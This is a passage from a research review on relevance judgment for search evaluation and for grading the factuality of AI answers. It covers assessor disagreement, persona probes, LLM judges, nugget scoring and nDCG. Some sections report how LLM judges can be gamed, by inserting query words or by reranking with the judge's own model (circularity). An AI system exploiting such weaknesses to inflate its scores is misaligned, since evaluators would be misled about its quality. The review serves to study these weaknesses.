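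A system can also do well because it suits the original assessors' taste. In Parry and colleagues' study, systems that used GPT-4o to reorder keyword search results dropped significantly in the ranking under the new judgments, while many traditional keyword systems hardly moved. The researchers also turned the new assessors' judgments into rankings and scored them against the original judgments. These rankings scored about 0.81 out of 1, and the best search systems already score 0.78 to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a system scoring above 0.81 may be fitted to one set of opinions rather than better at search.

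### On topic or useful

Assessors disagree partly because some look for items that are on topic and others for items that the reader needs. Saracevic contrasts library catalogs, which describe what a document is about, with search systems, which are meant to find what is relevant to someone's question. In a 2007 review, he distinguished several kinds of relevance. Topical relevance is a match between the subjects of the question and the item. Situational relevance, or utility, is the item's usefulness for the person's task or decision.

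William Goffman pointed out in the 1960s that even an on-topic document loses its relevance if the reader has just seen the same information elsewhere. In the 1970s, William Cooper argued that a search system ultimately has to be useful, and that an on-topic document may be useless because it is out of date or comes from a source the reader doesn't trust.

Test collections mostly judge relevance by topic. Voorhees lists their simplifying assumptions: topical similarity can stand in for relevance, each document's relevance is independent of the others, all relevant documents are equally desirable, the user's need doesn't change, and one set of judgments represents all users. She also reports critics' objection that "topical similarity is not utility". She defends the simplifications because they make experiments inexpensive and controlled, and because many techniques that did well in the laboratory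 went on to improve real search systems.

The simplifications carry over to AI graders, where they may do more harm. SAFE also judges claims one at a time, so its relevance check can't detect that a claim repeats an earlier one. A model could follow "Wildes represented John Lennon" with "Lennon was a client of Wildes", and both would be on topic. A check for topical relevance can reject ten statements about immigration agencies, but rejecting repeated or obvious claims requires some idea of what the reader already knows, and therefore of which reader the assessor should have in mind.

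### The asker, the expert and the ordinary reader

The person who asked the question seems the natural judge of relevance, because only that person knows what the question was for. In 1969, Wilfrid Lancaster tested the US National Library of Medicine's search service with 299 real requests and had the requesters judge the results. Other people are imperfect substitutes. In a 1994 study, students and librarians judged documents that the original users had already rated, and matched the users' ratings 57% of the time on one topic and 72% on another.

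Saracevic notes that tests use real askers less than any other kind of judge because they are the hardest to recruit. TREC's question writers are similar to real askers, but they are usually staff who invent a need and don't have to act on the answer. Al Harbi (2016) calls people who judge questions they didn't originate "secondary assessors" and notes that their judgments differ.

Askers also can't judge what they don't know is missing. In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron studied searches of 40,000 documents, run for two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit. Staff repeated each search until the lawyers were satisfied that they had enough to defend the point. The lawyers judged 79% of the retrieved documents relevant, but the searches found only about 20% of the relevant documents in the collection. Someone who has never heard of Leon Wildes could likewise be satisfied with a biography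 of him that leaves out the Lennon case.

Subject experts are better placed to notice such a gap. They also seem to agree more with each other. In a 1967 study of 16 documents on diabetes, agreement was 58% among medical researchers, 50% among medical students, and 40% to 44% among medical librarians. But in a psychology study from the same year, the correlation between assessors' ratings rose only from 0.41 at the lowest level of training to 0.44 at the highest. Saracevic cautiously concludes from all the studies that experts are more consistent and stricter, while people with less expertise accept more material as relevant. However, experts can agree with each other and still misjudge what a reader needs, as when immigration lawyers all reject an explanation of deferred action as too basic for a newcomer who might need it.

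Peter Bailey and colleagues compared three kinds of assessor in 2008. "Gold" assessors had written the questions and were experts in the task, "silver" assessors were experts who hadn't written the questions, and "bronze" assessors had not written the questions and were not experts. *Relevance Judgment Convergence Degree* (Zhu, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2022) puts the agreement among the groups at only about a third. Gold and silver judgments still ranked the search systems similarly, but bronze judgments gave a different ranking. The differences were small but consistent. An outside expert could therefore stand in for the asker when the aim was to rank systems, but a non-expert was a less safe substitute.

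The case for the ordinary reader is that a public system serves many people, and no single asker or expert represents them. Zhu and colleagues cite Birger Hjørland's argument that one person's idiosyncratic view shouldn't guide the design of information systems, and that a consensus matters more in practice. They also describe an experiment in which five online workers judged each document. The majority's verdict matched TREC's 77% of the time, although individual workers agreed poorly (kappa 0.195). Where the majority and TREC disagreed, the majority was more reliable. But a majority vote can exclude a legitimate minority view. If four of five assessors imagine the patient's family as the reader, the test won't account for what a medical reader needs.

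Demeester and colleagues avoid choosing a single reader. They treat an assessor's judgment as a prediction of what other people would think and estimate

p(R | i) = the probability that a random user finds an item relevant, given that an assessor put it at level i.

In practice they estimate this from items that two assessors have judged. In the invented example from earlier, assessor A called 12 of the padded biography's 20 claims relevant and assessor B called 10 relevant, with 8 claims in common. If one of them, picked at random, calls a claim relevant, the chance that the other agrees is (8 + 8) / (12 + 10), or 73%. If one calls it irrelevant, the chance that the other calls it relevant is (4 + 2) / (8 + 10), or 33%. A grader could then give a supported claim 0.73 of a point if an assessor called it relevant and 0.33 if not, instead of 1 or 0. The method assumes that assessors can, on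 average, put themselves in a user's position. Demeester and colleagues doubt that this always holds, especially for people who judge questions they didn't write.

Whose judgment an AI grader should use depends on the question. When a user has explained why they are asking, the assessor should apply that purpose, and the user is the best judge of it. Most questions come without an explanation, and then it is more honest to estimate relevance for a range of readers than to give one person's verdict. Experts are most useful for listing what a good answer must include. Few existing graders make this choice explicitly. FActScore's freelancers had not asked for the biographies and were not specialists in the people described. Saracevic would probably class them as "bystanders", his term for assessors who are neither users, specialists nor information professionals.

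### Testing scores with different personas

Hiring askers, experts and ordinary readers for every question is expensive. Researchers can more cheaply test how much a score depends on the assessor by assigning the same language model different roles. Mohtadi and Mackenzie (2026) did this with six models and 140 TREC questions in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*. They kept a standard relevance prompt fixed and added a sentence before it telling the model whom to act as.

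The models took on five roles: someone close to the question, an expert in the field, someone chosen to be far removed from it, a checker of evidence, and a professional rater of search results. For a question about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, the first three included a single parent who campaigned for education reform, a sociology professor, and a designer of nightclub interiors. In every role, the models judged the same short summaries of the documents.

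For the four larger models, the ranking of search systems stayed close to the one based on human judgments, with a tau of at least 0.86 for every role. The smallest Llama model was much less stable. On one set of questions, its tau fell from 0.90 without a persona to 0.63 when it acted as the evidence checker.

Individual systems sometimes moved a long way even when the overall ranking looked stable. With the smallest Llama model, one system moved 32 places in a list of 59. With the larger models, no system moved more than 12 places on the same questions, or more than 17 on a set of longer, more open-ended ones. Remote personas described by their professional skills, such as the nightclub designer, caused the largest average shifts, while expert personas described the same way caused some of the smallest.

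These experiments show how sensitive a grader is to its instructions, but they don't replace a survey of real readers. Mohtadi and Mackenzie cite earlier findings that personas don't reliably reproduce the variety of human judgments. In their tests, every persona lowered GPT-4o's average agreement with human assessors compared with using no persona. All six models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. Whether any model judges relevance well enough to replace people is a separate question. Mohtadi and Mackenzie recommend personas as a stress test. If one system's lead over another disappears when the assessor persona changes from a parent to a professor, the lead depends as much on the assessor as on the systems.

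## Can a language model judge relevance reliably?

Human relevance judgments are slow and expensive. According to *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, a typical TREC test takes six contractors two to four weeks. Training a model on relevance would take far more work, because someone would have to judge every new answer. Since late 2022, Microsoft's Bing has used language models alongside expert human assessors for most of its internal quality measures. Most research on such models concerns documents and passages rather than the claims in AI answers.

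### Rankings that match the human ones

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared the outcomes when NIST's assessors and a language model judged the same 77 sets of search results from 19 teams at TREC 2024. The questions came from Bing's logs, with their original wording and misspellings. For each of 27 questions, an assessor judged a pool of about 330 passages. GPT-4o judged the same passages using the open-source copy of Bing's method presented in *UMBRELA* (2024).

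UMBRELA's prompt contains one question and one passage. The model must consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches that, and how trustworthy the passage is. It then grades the passage from 0, if it has nothing to do with the question, to 3, if it is dedicated to the question and at least partly answers it.

Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the systems once by the human grades and once by the model's, then used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings. They scored the systems on recall, which is the share of relevant passages that a system found, and on nDCG, which gives more credit for relevant passages near the top of the list.

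| Score | Tau over all 27 questions | Average tau for a single question |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG, top 20 results | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| nDCG, top 100 results | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Recall, top 100 results | 0.93 | 0.83 |

A tau of 0.89 means that about 5% of the pairs of systems swapped order. For a single question, 22% did. The model's errors partly cancel out over many questions, as human assessors' quirks do. With random sets of nine questions, the first tau in the table fell from 0.89 to 0.77. Training compares answers to one question at a time, so the right-hand column better indicates how such a judge would perform as part of a reward.

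The researchers also tried two ways of combining the model with people. In one, the assessors saw only passages the model hadn't rejected, and in the other they also saw its grades. Neither brought the rankings noticeably closer to those from fully human judging. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the model's judgments can replace human ones for ranking systems. They didn't have the budget to have a second person judge the same passages, so they couldn't measure how well two people would have agreed. Parry and colleagues' human assessors produced rankings with a tau of 0.88 to 0.90 on other web queries, which suggests that the model's 0.89 is about as good as a second person would achieve.

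Rankings of search systems can agree closely even when the individual judgments behind them don't. For *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues, 2026), four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts graded 812 pairs of a query and a legal document. Three language models agreed with them only moderately (kappa 0.32 to 0.53) and tended to give higher grades. Yet the models' judgments often ranked 15 search systems almost as the auditors' combined judgments did (tau above 0.90), and sometimes came closer to that ranking than a single auditor's judgments did. Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, found much the same with Jev, a new model that returns decisions instead of text. It matched the reference grade exactly on 53% to 65% of items, but its rankings of systems had a tau of 0.90 to 0.93.

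The high correlations in both Brazilian studies are for scores that depend on the order of the results. Fernandes and colleagues found the models less reliable for precision and recall among the top ten results and advise against using the models for those scores. Factuality grading, like precision and recall, counts items regardless of their order, so this warning applies to it more directly than the high correlations do.

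### When the judge can also compete

Ian Soboroff of NIST is one of Upadhyay's coauthors, but he had argued against model judges two months earlier in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. He reasons that a search system and a relevance assessor do the same job, because both predict which documents are relevant. If developers had a model that did this very well, they would build it into the search system. The test would then compare one model with another, and human judgments would no longer affect the result.

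Soboroff also points out that no system can score higher than the judgments used to grade it. A system that is better than the judge will lose points for finding relevant documents that the judge rejected. Similarly, a judge that marks deferred action as irrelevant to Leon Wildes would penalize a model for explaining why the policy mattered in the Lennon case. Soboroff acknowledges that human judgments impose a ceiling too, but that ceiling is human performance. His argument doesn't depend on how good the judging model is, because although a stronger judge raises the ceiling, developers can use the same model in their systems.

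Researchers call this problem circularity. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had already warned of it and considered two reasons it might not matter. The judging model might be too expensive to run as a search engine, or it might have information that the search systems lack. Cost is a weak safeguard, since a developer can use an ordinary search engine to find candidates and the expensive model only to reorder the best of them.

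*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) describes an attempt to exploit this at the same TREC. A team from the University of Waterloo pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade and compare them using a different prompt from UMBRELA's, and submitted the resulting ranking. The entry placed fifth under UMBRELA's grades but 28th under the human assessors' grades.

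Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did something similar. They reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's own grades and scored them again. The reordering helped, because scores based on human judgments rose consistently. But UMBRELA could no longer tell which systems were better:

| Systems compared | Tau with the human ranking after reordering |
|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.63 |
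| Top 20 | 0.44 |
| Top 10 | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | −0.40 |

Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human judgments. This is the extreme case, because the same grades were used both to reorder the results and to score them. Even before the reordering, though, UMBRELA and the human assessors ranked the top 20 systems differently, with a tau of 0.51. Some of that disagreement may be noise, because there were only 27 questions and two human assessors might also have ranked such closely matched systems differently.

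Fernandes and Pereira also used Jev to reorder search results. Jev improved nDCG by 90% on web passages that a language model had labeled for relevance, and by 13% on the Brazilian court's legal documents, which human experts had labeled. Circularity may account for part of the difference, but the legal documents were also much longer, and Jev reordered only 100 of them per query, compared with 1,000 web passages.

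One solution is to give the judge information that the competing systems don't have. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) train a separate small model for each question on one human assessor's judgments, to copy that person's idea of relevance. With as few as 128 judgments per question, these models were more reliable than prompted language models. This works for a fixed test, but collecting enough judgments for training would be very expensive. Chen and colleagues trained on about 4,000 prompts, which at 128 judgments each would require more than 500,000 human judgments.

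### Query words and inflated grades

Alaofi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, looked at passages that language models had judged relevant but TREC's assessors had rejected. Many of these passages contained words from the query. They also found that inserting query words into an irrelevant text could lead a model to label it relevant.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated the effect of the words from the effect of the meaning. They took passages that both people and the models had judged irrelevant and put one sentence at the start of each. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentence was one of the following:

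- the query itself,
- a meaningless sentence that mentions "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of grouped words,
- a correct answer that avoids both words and says that "these orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger.

The four models tested were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Gemma gave the top grade to most of the irrelevant passages that began with the bare query, while Mistral and Qwen mostly did not. A correct answer phrased in different words usually got only a middling grade.

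This matters for graders that check claims one at a time, because claims often contain words from the question. VeriScore, for example, writes Wildes's name into even trivial claims about him.

Yu and colleagues also measured how often the models' grades differed from those of TREC's assessors. On the scale from 0 to 3, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages too high and only 5% to 12% too low. The models were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so discarding uncertain judgments can't catch the errors. They did better when they compared two passages. Swapping the order of the passages changed their choice in 24% to 45% of cases, but when their choice stayed the same, it was right 85% to 93% of the time.

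GPT-4o was also more generous than NIST's assessors at TREC in 2024. Both gave the top grade to 263 passages, but GPT-4o gave it to another 384 that the assessors graded one level lower. Some of these disagreements come from inferences that the assessor didn't accept. For a question about disposing of electronic devices, GPT-4o gave the top grade to a text about recycling batteries and light bulbs, but the assessor rejected it. The assessors made mistakes too. One gave the top grade to a passage about cancer among people of Eastern European heritage when the question was about the East Coast.

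Whether a model looks lenient can depend on which grades count as relevant. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) compare the grades GPT-4o and TREC's assessors gave passages from 2019. GPT-4o graded 47% of them irrelevant and the assessors 55%, so GPT-4o was more lenient about whether a passage was at least related to the question. But GPT-4o put only 20% in the top two grades, which require at least part of an answer, while the assessors put 27% there.

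### Right for the right reasons

A model might accept a relevant document because of a passage that has nothing to do with the question. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, tested for this with Wikipedia articles in which human assessors had highlighted every relevant passage. They first asked three models whether each article was relevant to a query. The ranges in the table cover two collections, and search systems had ranked the irrelevant articles highly.

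| Model | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90–94% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61–72% | 78–80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57–64% | 81–83% |

Llama judged almost every article relevant, while the two GPT models judged more than a quarter of the relevant articles irrelevant. So not all language models are lenient when they judge documents.

Saha and colleagues then had two of the models highlight the relevant parts of the relevant articles. Depending on the examples in the prompt, 53% to 62% of the text GPT-4.1-mini highlighted matched the assessors' highlighting, and the model found 67% to 84% of what they had marked. In one setup, Llama highlighted more than half of the article in about 81% of cases. Both models did worse when the relevant text was scattered over several passages. Because the highlighting came from a separate prompt, it shows whether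 a model can find the relevant text, but not why it judged the article relevant.

Saha and colleagues also disagree with Alaofi and colleagues about how much query words influence a model's relevance judgments. Among the irrelevant articles, the correlation between Llama's relevance estimates and a standard measure of word overlap was only 0.26 to 0.28. But search systems had ranked these articles near the top, so most probably shared many words with the query, and a narrow range of overlap makes any correlation look weaker. Yu and colleagues' inserted sentences test the influence of query words more directly, and the effect was strong for some models and weak for others.

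### An audit of 300 claims

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a rare check of a model that judges the relevance of claims. They audited the labels behind their relevance filter for 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models in their comparison of training methods. Two hundred claims came from biographies and 100 from answers to other factual requests, with at most one claim per answer.

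Two of the paper's authors labeled the claims independently, without seeing the automatic labels. For each claim, they saw the user's request, the sentence the claim came from, the sentences around it, and the evidence from the web and Wikipedia. They judged relevance as if the claim were true.

Their written rules define a claim as relevant if it gives information that the request asks for about its subject. For a biography, this includes any fact about the person's life, family, education, career, work or legacy. A claim is irrelevant if it

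- is mainly about something else, such as a related person, place or event,
- falls outside the scope of the request or adds detail that the user didn't ask for,
- is a remark about the answer, the task or the model.

When unsure, the annotators had to choose "irrelevant". After a check for blank labels and rule violations, the first annotator revised some labels, which may have raised the agreement slightly. Both annotators considered 24 of the 300 items not to be claims.

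| Comparison | Claims | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 266 | 84% | 0.54 |
| Model and first annotator | 267 | 84% | 0.62 |
| Model and second annotator | 296 | 78% | 0.53 |
| Model and both annotators, where they agreed | 224 | 86% | 0.62 |

So the model agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The 86% slightly overstates how reliable the model is, because that row leaves out the 42 claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

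The errors went almost entirely in one direction. The annotators confirmed 99% of the model's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones. Together with the agreement and the kappa, these shares imply roughly the following counts:

| | Annotators: relevant | Annotators: irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: relevant** | 157 | 2 |
| **Model: irrelevant** | 29 | 36 |

The annotators' rule for doubtful cases favored "irrelevant", so it can't explain why they overruled so many of the model's rejections. They also had no obvious motive to do so, since they argue in their paper that graders should take relevance into account.

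It would be a mistake to read these shares as error rates. The researchers spread the sample as evenly as they could over supported and unsupported claims and over the model's "relevant" and "irrelevant" labels, so it contains far more rejected claims than a typical answer does. The share of relevant claims that the filter wrongly removes depends on how many claims it removes overall. If the 99% and 55% held for any answer, the error rates would be as follows:

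| Claims removed per 100 | Relevant claims wrongly removed | Irrelevant claims wrongly kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7% | 9% |
| 40 | 23% | 3% |

The first row is closer to the real answers. For the model without factuality training, the filter removed about 12% of the supported claims in biographies and 20% of those in answers to other requests.

The audit also lowers the estimate of how much irrelevant material the filter found. Amatya and colleagues treat the drop of 4 to 15 points in precision as an upper bound. If only 55% of the removed claims were really irrelevant, the drop would shrink to about 2 to 8 points. This estimate is rough because the 55% covers both supported and unsupported claims, and only the supported ones raise precision.

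### Lenient with passages, strict with claims

Most studies of passages and documents find that judges are too lenient, while this judge of claims was too strict. Part of the difference comes from the share of items that are relevant, as in the dispute over SAFE's relevance check. Most claims in an answer are relevant, so most of a filter's mistakes will be removing relevant claims, even if its two error rates are nearly equal. Most search results are irrelevant, so a judge with equal error rates would look lenient. Given 90 irrelevant passages and 10 relevant ones, a judge that errs 10% of the time on each kind would wrongly accept 9 and wrongly reject 1.

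The same reasoning applies to Yu and colleagues' results. When their models gave yes-or-no judgments on the passages from 2019, they wrongly accepted 19% to 38% of all passages and wrongly rejected 4% to 11%. TREC's assessors had judged only 27% of the passages relevant. Dividing the errors by the number of passages of each kind gives a different picture:

| Model | Irrelevant passages accepted | Relevant passages rejected |
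|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 29% | 28% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 28% | 23% |

Only Gemma was clearly lenient. Mistral and Qwen erred about equally in both directions, and Llama was more likely to reject a relevant passage than to accept an irrelevant one.

GPT-4o was more lenient than NIST's assessors at TREC in 2024, and arithmetic alone doesn't explain the difference. The assessors called about half of the passages irrelevant, while GPT-4o called only a third irrelevant. If GPT-4o had misjudged relevant and irrelevant passages at the same rate, its totals would have been almost the same as the assessors'.

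The difference between a passage and a claim may also matter, because one useful sentence can make a whole passage relevant, while a claim has to be relevant by itself. The claim about deferred action looks off topic in a biography of Wildes when read alone. Amatya and colleagues' annotators saw the surrounding sentences, which could show why a claim was there. A model that saw only the claims would reject more of them.

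The people in these studies also applied different standards of relevance. The NIST assessor who rejected the text about batteries and light bulbs had a narrow idea of electronic devices, while Amatya and colleagues' annotators accepted any fact about a person's life. A model that applied one fixed standard could seem lenient compared with that assessor and strict compared with those annotators.

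## Is relevance a yes-or-no matter?

Assessors disagree most about borderline items, and a yes-or-no judgment doesn't show which items those are. In a biography of Wildes, the Lennon case and the year his firm opened would both count as relevant, although few readers would mind if the year were left out. Retrieval researchers had the same problem with documents and began to grade relevance by degree. Some graders of AI answers now do this with facts.

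### Half of the relevant documents were marginal

In TREC's early judgments, a document counted as relevant if a single sentence in it had to do with the question, as Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) point out in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*. A search system therefore earned as much credit for finding a passing mention as for finding a thorough article.

In *Liberal relevance criteria of TREC* (2002), Eero Sormunen measured how common passing mentions were. Assessors regraded documents from the pools for 38 questions from the seventh and eighth TREC, using a four-point scale. About half of the documents TREC had called relevant were marginal, meaning that they told the reader nothing beyond what the description of the question already contained.

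Searchers seem to have little trouble recognizing highly relevant documents. In *The influence of relevance levels on the effectiveness of interactive information retrieval* (Vakkari and Sormunen, 2004), 26 people searched for documents on four TREC questions and recognized nearly all of the highly relevant ones.

### Discounted cumulative gain

Grades are of little use without a score that takes them into account. Järvelin and Kekäläinen proposed one based on two observations: a highly relevant document is worth more than a marginal one, and a document far down the list is worth less because the searcher may never reach it. If G(i) is the grade of the document at rank i, the discounted cumulative gain (DCG) down to that rank is

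- DCG(1) = G(1),
- DCG(i) = DCG(i − 1) + G(i) / log_b(i) for every later rank.

The base b of the logarithm reflects how patient the searcher is. With a base of 2, the first two documents get full credit, the fourth gets half, and the 1,024th gets a tenth. Dividing a ranking's DCG by the DCG of the best possible ordering gives nDCG, the score that Upadhyay and colleagues used to compare human and model judgments.

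Suppose two systems search for pages about Leon Wildes. The collection contains an obituary (grade 3), a magazine profile (grade 2) and three pages that mention him in passing (grade 1 each).

| Rank | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passing mention (1) | Obituary (3) |
| 2 | Passing mention (1) | Unrelated page (0) |
| 3 | Passing mention (1) | Magazine profile (2) |
| 4 | Unrelated page (0) | Unrelated page (0) |

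System A's DCG is 1 + 1/1 + 1/1.58 = 2.63, and System B's is 3 + 0 + 2/1.58 = 4.26. If every relevant page counted as 1 instead, the order would be reversed:

| Score | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant pages found | 3 | 2 |
| DCG with yes-or-no judgments | 2.63 | 1.63 |
| DCG with grades | 2.63 | 4.26 |
| nDCG with grades | 0.43 | 0.70 |

System B wins only because, under these grades, an obituary counts as much as three passing mentions. If an obituary were worth less than about 1.8 passing mentions, with the profile halfway between the two, System A would win again. Someone therefore has to decide how much each grade is worth as well as which grade each document deserves.

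### Vital and okay facts

The idea of unequal weights matters more here than the discount for rank, because the claims in an AI answer don't form a ranked list. NIST applied that idea to facts in 2003, when it tested systems on 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?". Voorhees describes the method in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*. An assessor read all the systems' answers, along with a definition by the question's author, and listed the facts they contained. Each fact, or nugget, had to be specific enough for the assessor to decide whether an answer included it. The assessor then marked as vital the nuggets that a good definition must include. Later descriptions of the method call the rest "okay".

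For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the vital nuggets were his acting career, his accident and his treatment. His autobiography and two kinds of activism were okay nuggets. A system lost credit for omitting a vital nugget, but omitting an okay one didn't affect its credit. One answer mentioned Reeve's career and accident but not his treatment, so its recall was 2/3.

Precision was harder to measure, because assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in an answer. Voorhees used length instead. Each nugget in the answer, vital or okay, earned an allowance of 100 characters, and precision fell once the answer exceeded its total allowance:

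P = 1 − (length − allowance) / length

The final score combined precision and recall, with β setting how much more recall counted:

F = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R)

This was an early penalty for padding, since filler made an answer longer without adding to its allowance. But the penalty was weak. Voorhees set β at 5, so an answer with every vital nugget and twice its allowed length would still have scored 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.67 if precision and recall had been weighted equally.

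Two assessors independently listed nuggets and scored the eight sets of answers for each question. Their rankings differed only in the order of two systems with nearly identical scores.

### When one assessor decides what is vital

The split between vital and okay worked less well in the larger tests that followed. In *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) showed that many questions had only one or two vital nuggets. For the F-16 fighter jet, the only vital nugget was that the first ones were built in 1974. Any answer without that date scored zero, however much else it explained. On 41 of the 64 questions in the 2004 test, more than half of the systems' answers scored zero, so the scores couldn't distinguish mediocre answers from useless ones.

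Lin and Demner-Fushman's remedy was to let more people vote. Nine more assessors labeled NIST's existing nuggets as vital or okay, working quickly and without looking at any documents. A nugget's weight was the number of people who called it vital, divided by the highest such number for that question. Recall became the total weight of the nuggets in the answer divided by the total weight of all nuggets on the list. For AARP, the American organization for older people, the weights included:

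| Nugget | NIST's label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Largest seniors' organization | Vital | 1.0 |
| Members must be 50 or older | Vital | 0.9 |
| More than 30 million members | Vital | 0.8 |
| Volunteers do most of the work | Okay | 0.2 |
| Shortened its name to attract baby boomers | Okay | 0.0 |

Here the vote confirmed the original labels. Over all three years of tests, it also reduced the number of questions on which the median score was zero, and the resulting rankings were closer to those of individual assessors:

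| | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 64 | 75 |
| Median score of zero, NIST's labels | 22 | 41 | 44 |
| Median score of zero, pooled votes | 17 | 23 | 27 |
| Average tau between NIST's ranking and another assessor's | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Average tau between the pooled ranking and one assessor's | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The last row slightly overstates how well the method works, because each assessor's own votes were part of the pool. Most of the gain in agreement came from adding a second assessor. The number of zero scores kept falling until there were about five assessors, the number Lin and Demner-Fushman recommend.

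NIST tried pooled votes on a larger scale in 2006. In *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, Dang and Lin (2007) report that scores based on pooled votes and scores based on one assessor's labels had a correlation of 0.987 for whole systems but 0.870 for single questions. With pooled votes, 617 of the 1,711 pairs of systems differed significantly, compared with 557 under one assessor's labels. The assessors who had written the nuggets also labeled them a second time and sometimes changed their labels. For Prince Edward's wedding, one assessor first labeled the couple's long courtship vital and later okay.

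Dang and Lin also object that their own pooled weights describe a "mythical average user", whereas a single assessor is at least a real person. They therefore tried scoring each answer under each assessor's labels and averaging the scores. Suppose a Beatles fan considers only the Lennon case vital, while a law student considers three other facts about Wildes vital. An answer that gives only the Lennon case has a recall of 1/4 under pooled votes, since all four facts have equal weight. Its recall is 1 under the fan's labels and 0 under the law student's, so the average is 1/2. In the 2006 data the two methods gave almost the same results, but they could diverge on questions where different groups of readers want different facts.

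### Automating nuggets at TREC 2024

Listing nuggets by hand takes a long time. In 2024, TREC ran a track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes an answer from documents found by a search system. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4o did the assessor's work for the track's 301 questions. GPT-4o read the relevant passages, listed at most 30 short nuggets, and labeled each vital or okay. It then cut the list to the top 20 and checked which of those nuggets each answer contained. The main score was the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully covered.

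NIST's assessors did the same work for 56 of the questions and 45 systems. They edited a draft list from GPT-4o for 36 questions, which took about an hour each, and wrote the list themselves for the other 20, which took about two and a half hours each. The system ranking from the fully automatic scores had a tau of 0.89 with the ranking based on edited lists and 0.73 with the one based on handwritten lists. Part of that gap comes from the smaller number of questions, since tau fell to 0.83 when the researchers used only 20 of the edited lists. GPT-4o's drafts may also have influenced the assessors.

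Agreement on single questions was much lower, with an average tau of 0.36 to 0.54. A tau of 0.5 means that the two rankings put a quarter of the pairs of systems in opposite order. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the automatic method isn't suitable for diagnosing individual answers, which also counts against using it as a reward.

*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* by Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024) gives an example of how the two methods can diverge. The question was how African rulers contributed to the triangle trade. GPT-4o listed nine vital nuggets and found four of them in one answer, for a score of 44%. The assessor's edited list had six vital nuggets, and the assessor found only one of them in the same answer, for 17%. GPT-4o rated the fact that rulers waged wars to capture slaves as vital, while the assessor rated it only okay. They also disagreed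 about what the answer contained. Both lists included the fact that rulers transported captives to coastal forts, and GPT-4o accepted the answer's phrase "to the coast" as a match, but the assessor didn't.

GPT-4o also called more facts vital than the human assessors did. On the 36 questions with edited lists, it named about 12 vital facts per question and the assessors named about 9. On the other 20 questions, it named 13 and they named 8.

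Agreement improved when people edited the nugget lists and GPT-4o only matched nuggets to answers, with the average tau for a single question rising from 0.49 to 0.66. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz proposes the same division of labor, in which people decide which facts matter and models do the repetitive matching. She also warns that experts who start from a model's suggestions may approve them without checking them carefully.

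### Removing or falsifying the key fact

Factuality graders that weight every claim equally can miss the error that matters most. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tests this with VITALERRORS, a set of 6,733 questions. GPT-4o answered each question in a paragraph, then made two altered copies, one without the most important piece of information and one with that piece falsified. For example, when asked which tribe Geronimo belonged to, GPT-4o answered Apache, then removed that sentence from one copy and changed the tribe to Sioux in the other.

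Wanner and colleagues compared ordinary scores with their own, called VITAL. For VITAL, GPT-4o labels each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question, regardless of whether it is true. Precision is then the share of vital claims that are supported, and recall is the share of vital nuggets that the answer covers. A stricter version flags the whole answer if even one vital claim is unsupported or one vital nugget is missing. For the 3,000 questions with a single correct answer, the results were:

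| Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all claims (FActScore) | 83% | 83% | 77% |
| Precision, vital claims | 73% | 72% | 49% |
| Recall, all nuggets | 28% | 19% | 23% |
| Recall, vital nuggets | 52% | 27% | 37% |
| Answers flagged for an unsupported vital claim | 45% | 42% | 90% |
| Answers flagged for a missing vital nugget | 54% | 68% | 68% |

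Falsifying the key fact lowered ordinary precision by only 6 points but lowered precision on vital claims by 24. Removing the fact clearly lowered recall but had almost no effect on either precision score, so weighting claims by importance doesn't make precision sensitive to omissions.

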